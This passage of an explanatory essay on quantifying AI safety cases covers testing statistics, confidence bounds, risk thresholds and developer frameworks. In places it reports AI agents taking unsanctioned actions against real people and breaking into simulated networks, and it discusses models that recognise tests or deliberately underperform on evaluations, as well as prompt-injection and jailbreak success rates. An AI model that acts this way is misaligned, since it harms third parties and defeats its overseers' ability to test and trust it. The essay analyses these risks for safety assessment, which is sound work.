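AISI's 29.2% is therefore not the chance that Astra will attack someone when a customer uses it. An analyst needs at least two more numbers to estimate that risk. Suppose customers give Astra 10,000 tasks a year that resemble AISI's, and the normal safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks. That gives 10,000 × 0.292 × 0.001, or about three completed attacks a year. The number of tasks and the safeguards' failure rate are invented, and the result is as sensitive to each of them as it is to AISI's measurement.

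The 29.2% result is useful even though the classifiers were off, because a developer needs to know what the model would do if they failed. It is a reasonable number for the branch of an event tree where the classifiers fail, provided the analyst doesn't multiply it by a classifier failure rate that assumes an ordinary, harmless model.

The estimated probability of harm depends on which runs are counted. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, and some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. OpenAI says AISI had disabled the classifiers and given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. Dividing all the incidents by 122 would give an average over seven models and two networks, which isn't the rate for any model a company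 might release.

Developers' own figures can instead be too high to represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that these rates don't represent average use. They are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by a day's traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of bad answers.

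### What a record without failures can show

GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in AISI's simulation, but its true success rate could still be above zero. A simple calculation shows how high it could be.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the value at which it would happen only 5% of the time, set

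(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The coding agent made forty escape attempts and none succeeded, so the rule gives an upper bound of 7.5% on its success rate, close to the exact figure of about 7%.

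AISI's two nonzero percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the upper bound on GPT-5.5's true rate is about 6%, so observing no attacks doesn't rule out a true rate as high as the one AISI observed for Sol. Astra's true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 18% to 43%.

The rule of three requires a very large amount of testing when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock showed this for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.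 If one person died along the way, the 3 would become about 4.7, and the cars would need to drive roughly 435 million miles.

AI developers can run tests faster than cars can drive, but their tests must also cover far more use. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Even if it had got none, the upper bound on its rate of serious misbehavior would have been about one in 18,000 tasks. A service handling a million similar tasks a day could still have about 55 serious failures daily at that rate.

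These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays the same. For cars, these assumptions are roughly reasonable as long as the roads and the software don't change much. For AI, each of them can be badly wrong. A thousand test prompts reworded from ten originals are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its good results are little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI warned in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

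Adversaries cause a different problem from chance hazards, such as bad weather for a driverless car, because they search for inputs that make a model fail and reuse the ones they find. The failure rate can then jump from one in a million to nearly one in one for anyone who knows such an input.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only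 if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is closer to what a safety case needs, but it still covers only the attackers that OpenAI has built.

The last assumption fails whenever the developer changes the model. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. More runs with Sol would have tightened the bound on its success rate, but would not have shown that its successors would break in.

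GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which, by the same reasoning in reverse, suggests a true success rate of about 78% or higher. That estimate applies only to this network and to the model with its safeguards off. No human security team was there to respond, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. However, AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

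The cost of an attack also changes between model versions. A successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an uplift model that used the older figure for the newer version would overstate the attacker's costs by a factor of about 2.5. A developer that releases a new version has to start counting clean trials again from zero, unless it has a reason beyond the old record to expect the new model to behave the same way.

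## How far a probability estimate can be trusted

Suppose the safety case for the coding agent puts the chance of a leaked password at 1 in 100,000 per task. A reviewer also has to judge the reasoning behind that figure, which might rely on unrepresentative tests or contain a spreadsheet error. She might be 99% confident that the true probability is no higher than stated. A safety case needs both the estimate of the agent's risk and the level of confidence in the argument for it, because doubt about the argument adds to the risk that anyone can reasonably claim.

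### What 99% confidence is worth

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how much doubt about an estimate adds to the probability of failure. Let p be the true probability that a system fails on a given occasion. Because p is unknown, an expert's beliefs about it form a distribution, and the probability of failure on the next occasion is the average of p over that distribution. Few experts can describe a whole distribution. They may be willing to say only that they have confidence 1 − x that p is below y.

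Many distributions fit that statement, so Bloomfield and colleagues look for the one with the highest average. The expert has put a weight of 1 − x on values below y, and the worst case moves all of it up to y. The remaining weight, x, could lie anywhere above y, and the worst case moves it to 1, where failure is certain. The average is then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the reviewer, the doubt x is 0.01 and the claimed risk y is 0.00001, so the bound is about 0.01001. Her 99% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 therefore supports a claim of only about 1 in 100. Nearly all of the bound comes from her doubt, so cutting that doubt to 0.1% would reduce the bound nearly tenfold, while an agent ten times safer would leave it almost unchanged.

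An expert who needs to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 could do so by arguing for 1 in 10,000 with 99.91% confidence. A claim of 1 in 100,000 requires more than 99.999% confidence in an even lower probability. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them. Even with a proof of perfection, someone who is 99.9% sure that a system can never fail can claim only 1 in 1,000.

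The worst case is too pessimistic because it assumes that a wrong estimate means certain failure, which is rarely true. If the reviewer could show that the estimate is off by at most a factor of 100, her bound would improve to about 1 in 50,000. But she would have to justify that factor, which would be hard for an AI system under attack because one published trick can push the failure rate close to 1.

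Even without assuming the worst case, uncertainty about a failure probability tends to raise its average, because the probability can't be less than zero but can be far higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which the most likely value is 3 in 1,000 but the average is 1 in 100. They also asked 12 specialists to judge a safety-critical system. Three distrusted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions, yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was 1 in 100.

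British nuclear practice makes some allowance for doubt about probability estimates. At the Sizewell B reactor, doubts about how the protection software had been developed led to a reliability claim ten times weaker. A study of computers in the nuclear industry proposed supplementing ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") with ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"). Extra testing can satisfy ACARP without changing the system, because it reduces doubt about the estimate. Regulators had not adopted the principle by 2007.

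### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the argument instead. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Setting P(X | not A) to 1 in the formula for this total gives the bound above.

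The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For the password estimate, the theory might wrongly treat attempts as independent, the model might omit the package store, and the calculation might contain an error. Even people with every reason to be careful make mistakes; hospital staff, for example, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

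Extremely small probability estimates are poor guides to the actual risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider were below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the physics is wrong and on what would happen if it were.

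A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For the coding agent, one argument might be that the network block works and another that the agent never holds a real password. The case fails only if both are wrong. If the same engineer set up both safeguards from the same mistaken diagram, the second argument adds much less.

### Confidence across many sub-claims

The main claim in a safety case usually rests on many smaller ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies how doubt builds up across these claims, using part of the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. It applies Assurance 2.0, a method that assesses confidence through the logic of the argument, the probability of its claims, the search for defeaters and the risks that remain (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024).

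The main claim in the chosen part of the safety case is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five days, and the shutdown to happen within one more. Each of these three claims has a supporting assumption, and another assumption connects them to the main claim, making seven components.

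Barrett and colleagues gave the components illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% and combined them in two ways. Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The "sum of doubts" method adds up how far confidence in each component falls short of 100%, then subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the overall confidence is zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence, which Barrett and colleagues consider extremely difficult. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

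Multiplying the probabilities of a safety case's claims gives the right overall probability only when every claim must be true and the claims are independent. Monitoring and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget, in which case they tend to succeed or fail together. If two claims are each 90% likely, multiplication gives 81%, but the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Adding the two 10% doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives 80%, which is the lowest the chance can be however the claims are related.

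The error is larger when the sub-claims are alternative reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose escape tests and a mathematical proof would each be enough to show that the sandbox holds. If confidence in each is 90% and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, which leaves 99% confidence. Multiplying the two confidences would give 81%, because it treats the second piece of evidence as another way for the argument to fail. Multiplication also gives a lower result when an engineer replaces one vague step with five careful ones.

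Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed the method, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that both give very low results and largely fail to reflect the argument's structure. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. The 99.3% figure is therefore a warning about arguments in which every part must hold, not a requirement for AI safety cases in general. Barrett and colleagues themselves say that other structures might do better.

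They also looked for a better source of the input probabilities. They used language models in place of the experts who make, discuss and revise the estimates, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But repeatability alone doesn't make the estimates trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be repeatable too.

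Barrett and colleagues propose using probability estimates only to decide which defeaters to investigate first. A defeater scores higher if it is likely to prove true or if refuting it would greatly raise confidence, and lower if investigating it would take a lot of work. In their example, the doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new attack within a day scores 1.38, and the doubt about whether managers would shut the system down despite pressure to keep it running scores 0.85, so the team would investigate monitoring first.

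They conclude that credible figures are very hard to get but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. They recommend that developers assess confidence systematically as models become more capable, that the field write standard guidelines for doing so, and that outsiders help look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong.

### Calculations that hide bad evidence

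Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument and tried to make each one produce an implausible answer. They succeeded with nine and had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

In one case, Graydon and Holloway examined a system with 21 hazards, for which a technique gave about 80% support to the claim that engineers had dealt with them all. They then made the evidence for one hazard very poor, cutting its support from 80% to 5%, but support for the overall claim fell only to 76.5%. When they relabeled 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, overall support dropped to 7.9%. The strong evidence for the other hazards had hidden the weak evidence for one, and the result depended on how the hazards were grouped. With another technique, reducing trust in the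 completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the twelve techniques gives trustworthy answers, and they say that whoever proposes a technique has to show that it does. They don't attribute the problem to probability theory. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. That removes one objection, but only a comparison with real outcomes could show that the method is accurate.

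Graydon and Holloway also worry that a calculated figure looks more reliable than a verbal judgment based on the same evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about how the seals would perform in the cold. Verbal judgments can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to a major failure.

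### Risks that nobody listed and tests that a model recognizes

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer complain that AI developers give no numbers at all. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but it represents only their own views. They reviewed frameworks from five companies, the latest from March 2025, and none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how to estimate it.

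The frameworks instead identified foreseeable dangers and described safeguards for them. Collman and colleagues object that the total risk also includes dangers nobody has foreseen. They also think that a company that poorly understands a danger should report a wide range of risk estimates rather than leave the danger out. Anthropic's policy, for example, recognized the potential risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. Some of the companies have since replaced these frameworks, but a list of known dangers still can't show that the total risk is low.

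They expect critics to say that any published numbers would be wrong, and answer that a main reason to publish them is to expose them to criticism. This is compatible with what Graydon and Holloway found, because it is useful to publish a rough estimate so that others can challenge its assumptions, even if the estimate would be a poor basis for approving a system. An estimate for unforeseen dangers would still be mostly guesswork.

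Collman and colleagues also warn that capable models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A related problem arises if a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual. The formula from Ord and colleagues shows the effect, here with invented numbers. Clean test runs justify an estimate of one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. There is a 5% chance that the model recognizes the tests, in which case it fails once in 100 real tasks. The overall estimate is then

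0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about six times the original figure. Even a million more clean runs couldn't bring it below 0.0005, because a model that recognizes the tests would pass those as well.

Lowering that figure requires a different kind of evidence. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash when tested. They criticize AI safety cases for resting mainly on the developer's failure to find problems at release. For the coding agent, a barrier that works whatever the model does would be useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the model behaving normally during a test.

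### Bands, bounds and comparisons

Developers can avoid false precision by giving up exact probabilities. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true only if the evidence for it is consistent, has a clear meaning, and comes from a trusted source using a sound method. If the argument depends on an uncertain claim, the conclusion is uncertain too, however many other claims are marked true.

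Hafver and colleagues would accept no argument with unresolved uncertainty, a strict standard that probably rules out most claims about a frontier model's behavior. Under their method, people can still treat a claim as an assumption if they can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. "The agent has no internet access" might qualify, but "the agent will never try to get out" would not. Hafver and colleagues have not yet validated the method on real cases.

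A less drastic option is to give the probability as a numerical band. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad categories of likelihood and impact. A band suggests less precision than a single figure, though the true value can still lie outside it.

The bound x + y − xy is extremely cautious. It requires only one statement from the expert, and it never understates the risk if that statement is justified. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a number that is conservative at one stage of an analysis may not be conservative at the next. For example, an uplift model subtracts the damage that criminals do without an AI assistant from the total, so a seemingly cautious overestimate of that damage makes the assistant look safer than it is.

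Comparing options is often more reliable than estimating the risk of any one of them, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using confidence figures partly to make such comparisons. In the event tree for the coding agent, the company could expect 0.65 leaks a year, or 0.5 with a perfect monitor and 0.2 with an automatic stop. If the agent meets malicious files ten times as often as expected, the figures become 6.5, 5 and 2, and the automatic stop is still the better choice. The automatic stop would still be better if it failed almost two times in three, provided staff stepped in as often as before.

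If staff no longer kept watch because they trusted the automatic stop, the device would lose its advantage once it failed more than one time in six. A comparison can therefore be wrong when an error affects one option more than the other. Comparing the options also can't show whether two leaks a year would be acceptable.

### Decisions that a weak number can support

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. Graydon and Holloway, replying to a similar argument, say that needing an answer doesn't make a technique reliable. Both points are sound, and how reliable a technique needs to be depends on the decision.

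A possible flaw in an analysis undermines a low risk estimate much more than a high one. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, and there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed. The overall risk is still at least 9.9%. If the analysis instead puts the chance of harm at one in a million, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk could be anything up to about 1%.

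A rough estimate can be a good reason to add a control, keep an existing limit or delay a release. It can also help a developer choose between two controls or decide what to test next. But it is a weak basis for removing a safeguard when the estimated remaining risk is tiny, or for releasing a system that could kill thousands of people when the estimated chance of that is one in a million. Those decisions need evidence that reduces the uncertainty, such as a second, independent argument or a barrier that people can check.

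How precise an estimate needs to be also depends on the cost of the control. Suppose that having a second engineer approve the coding agent's changes costs $30,000 a year and halves the damage from bad code. If that damage is plausibly between $100,000 and $2 million a year, the control saves at least $50,000 a year and is worth adopting, even though the top of the range is twenty times the bottom. If the damage could be as low as $20,000, the control might save only $10,000, and the company would need a better estimate or another reason to adopt it.

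## How low the risk must be, and who decides

The company needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether two leaks a year are acceptable. Most criteria are one of four types, shown here for the coding agent.

| Type | Example | What the company needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probability limit | At most one leaked password in ten years | A trustworthy estimate of the leak rate |
| Comparison with a baseline | No more leaks than the engineers caused before they had the agent | The engineers' leak rate as well as the agent's |
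| Capability threshold | The agent can't find unknown flaws in a well-defended network | A test of ability, and a reason to think that agents below the threshold are safe enough |
| Judgment in words | Leaks are "sufficiently unlikely" | Someone with the authority to interpret the words |

Whether the agent passes can depend on the type of criterion. With the automatic stop, the event tree gave 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years. The agent therefore fails a limit of one leak in ten years, but it passes a comparison with the engineers if they used to leak a password every two years.

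### Numerical limits in older industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks at work, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for a worker. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, because others impose the risk on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same public limit to nuclear sites and regards a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those two figures, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so an operator at 1 in 20,000 must still look for further reductions.

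Other regulators' figures cover different people and periods:

| Rule | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | One worker's death, per year |
| Britain, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | One person's death, per year |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | One person's death, per year |
| US reactors, accident goal | About 5 in 10 million | Prompt death of an average person living within a mile, per year |
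| US reactors, cancer goal | About 2 in a million | Cancer death of an average person living within ten miles, per year |
| EU automated driving | 1 in 10 million | Any death, per hour of operation |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |

The US reactor goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, were first set relative to existing risks. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. The yearly figures come from applying these percentages to American death rates at the time. Individual plants are not required to meet the goals. According to Koessler and colleagues, US nuclear regulators use such figures indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

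The EU figure comes from the 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The European Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and calls it indicative. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

The British public limit and the EU figure measure different risks, so neither is simply stricter. The British limit allows one particular person a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, while the EU figure allows a 1 in 10 million chance, per hour of operation, that the vehicle kills anyone. A driverless taxi that runs day and night for a year operates for about 8,800 hours, so at the EU figure it has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing someone. If 10,000 neighbors of a nuclear site each faced the British limit, one of them would die every year on average.

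AI can affect a whole population, so a criterion for frontier AI has to address how many people one event could kill as well as the risk to each individual. A model that added a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of 340 million Americans would meet the "broadly acceptable" standard and kill about 340 of them a year. A model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all of them at once would also meet the standard, because the risk to each person is the same.

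### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) call a limit on estimated risk a risk threshold. They consider it the most principled standard because it directly sets how much risk is too much, but they think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to apply it. They therefore recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use it to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those.

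Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. A company decides that its model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack on hospitals by at most 0.1 percentage points. Experts work through a risk model and estimate the increase at three levels of ability:

- 0.02 points if the model can solve moderately hard hacking exercises
- 0.08 points if it can solve very hard ones
- 0.5 points if it can find unknown flaws in real systems by itself

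The capability threshold belongs at the third level, where the safeguards must cut the risk at least fivefold. A cautious company would put the threshold at the second level, since 0.08 is uncomfortably close to the limit. Testers can then check which level a new model has reached without repeating the estimate.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated limit makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its new product carries is acceptable. The company can also replace one safeguard with a better one, provided the risk stays below the limit. But a strict limit gives people an incentive to produce low estimates. The same ability can also do both harm and good, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. And somebody has to decide how much weight to give the benefits and the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty. For these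 reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right, given how easily a confidence calculation can hide bad evidence. The weak point of their method is the expert estimate that links an ability to a probability of harm.

Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk limit that was supposed to justify them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capability, estimated risk or in other ways. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. None of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed gave a figure for acceptable remaining risk. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking,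 weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, but it has published no limit to compare the estimates with.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must set acceptance criteria for each serious risk it identifies. For hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers. Each tier is based on what the model can do and may also include an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.

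The Code lets the developer decide what probability is acceptable, but the developer must explain how it uses the tiers to make decisions and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people bypass. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable and justifies that finding in writing. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which makes it similar to a safety case with operating limits.

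OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets these requirements. It has three tiers for hacking. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public resources, or some technical help with known attack methods. A model in the middle tier gives small groups substantial uplift, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The top tier closely resembles the Critical level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

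OpenAI's safety margin comes partly from how it handles uncertainty. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and it treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound. But a reviewer can't check the size of this margin the way an engineer can check how far a reactor's fuel tube stays below the 2,200 °F limit.

### "Sufficiently minimize" and "a strong argument"

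OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. It does not define either standard with a number. The final decision is qualitative and depends on the tiers, the margins and what the company calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised that if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Anthropic has since dropped the commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. The July 2026 version of the policy explains that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

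Anthropic now has one standard for the industry and another for its own decisions. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It says it cannot commit to following all of these recommendations unilaterally. For its own decisions, it publishes reports on whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks.

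These standards could lead to different decisions about the same model. Read literally, OpenAI's wording rules out a model whose risk is above the acceptable level, however useful the model is. Under Anthropic's standard for itself, a large enough benefit could justify the same risk. The difference may be smaller in practice, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell what goes into its holistic judgment.

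"More likely" also needs a baseline. If ten developers release equally capable assistants without safeguards, each can say that its product adds almost nothing to what the other nine provide. Yet in the earlier uplift example, the ten together would have raised successful attacks from 1 to 20 a year. Both companies avoid this problem in some of their capability thresholds by fixing the baseline at a date. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for new kinds of biological or chemical weapon.

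### What "more than 50 deaths" means

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to certain kinds of disaster. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same definition, but mentions only deaths.

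These figures define which harms count but not how probable those harms may be, though people often mistake them for a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two models could each contribute to an accident that kills 60 people, one with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 and the other with a chance of 1 in 10 million. The accident is large enough to count in both cases. Only the word "material" in the law might distinguish the two cases, and the law attaches no number to it.

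The British Health and Safety Executive has a criterion that uses the same number of deaths but also limits their probability. It regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. No AI law or company framework discussed here sets such a limit.

The confusion spread in October 2026, when journalists obtained a federal bill drafted by Anthropic. The bill would let the government seek to block a model only if the model could cause harm on about California's scale through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* remarks that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics complained the bill would let technology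 firms dictate acceptable body counts.

The critics have a point, because the bill's power to block a model wouldn't cover smaller disasters. But that doesn't make 49 deaths acceptable, any more than a law against grand theft permits shoplifting. A more serious gap is that the bill doesn't say how likely the harm must be. Almost any capable model "could" contribute to 50 deaths, so the bill might cover nearly every frontier model or hardly any, depending on the probability a judge requires before acting.

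Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. In its scaling policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. The company addresses California's definition in separate documents. A statement from Anthropic that catastrophic risk is low therefore covers different harms depending on which document it appears in.

### Limits measured by perplexity

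On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It presents human control as a reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, and they would use perplexity and other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

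Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower figure means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The third column below converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

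| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The last row is a forecast, not a limit. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people attack the safety cases, by the time the models are first used. He also wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI gives no number for that limit in either post.

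Perplexity is useful for this purpose because developers already track it closely, and it can show that a model has become more capable before anyone knows which new abilities to test for. But Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their figures aren't comparable. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and near it a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its product became much more dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at the AI evaluation organization METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone.

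Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer examination. Perplexity seems suited to much the same use. A perplexity limit would be a very indirect capability threshold, and someone would still have to argue that models within it are safe enough.

### Companies, regulators or the public

Companies know their models best and can revise a limit within weeks. Koessler and colleagues encourage them to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. But a company earns money from a release while other people bear much of the harm, which gives it a reason to find the risk acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Competition also puts the first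 company to adopt a strict limit at a disadvantage. OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and Anthropic dropped its absolute commitment because of competitive pressure.

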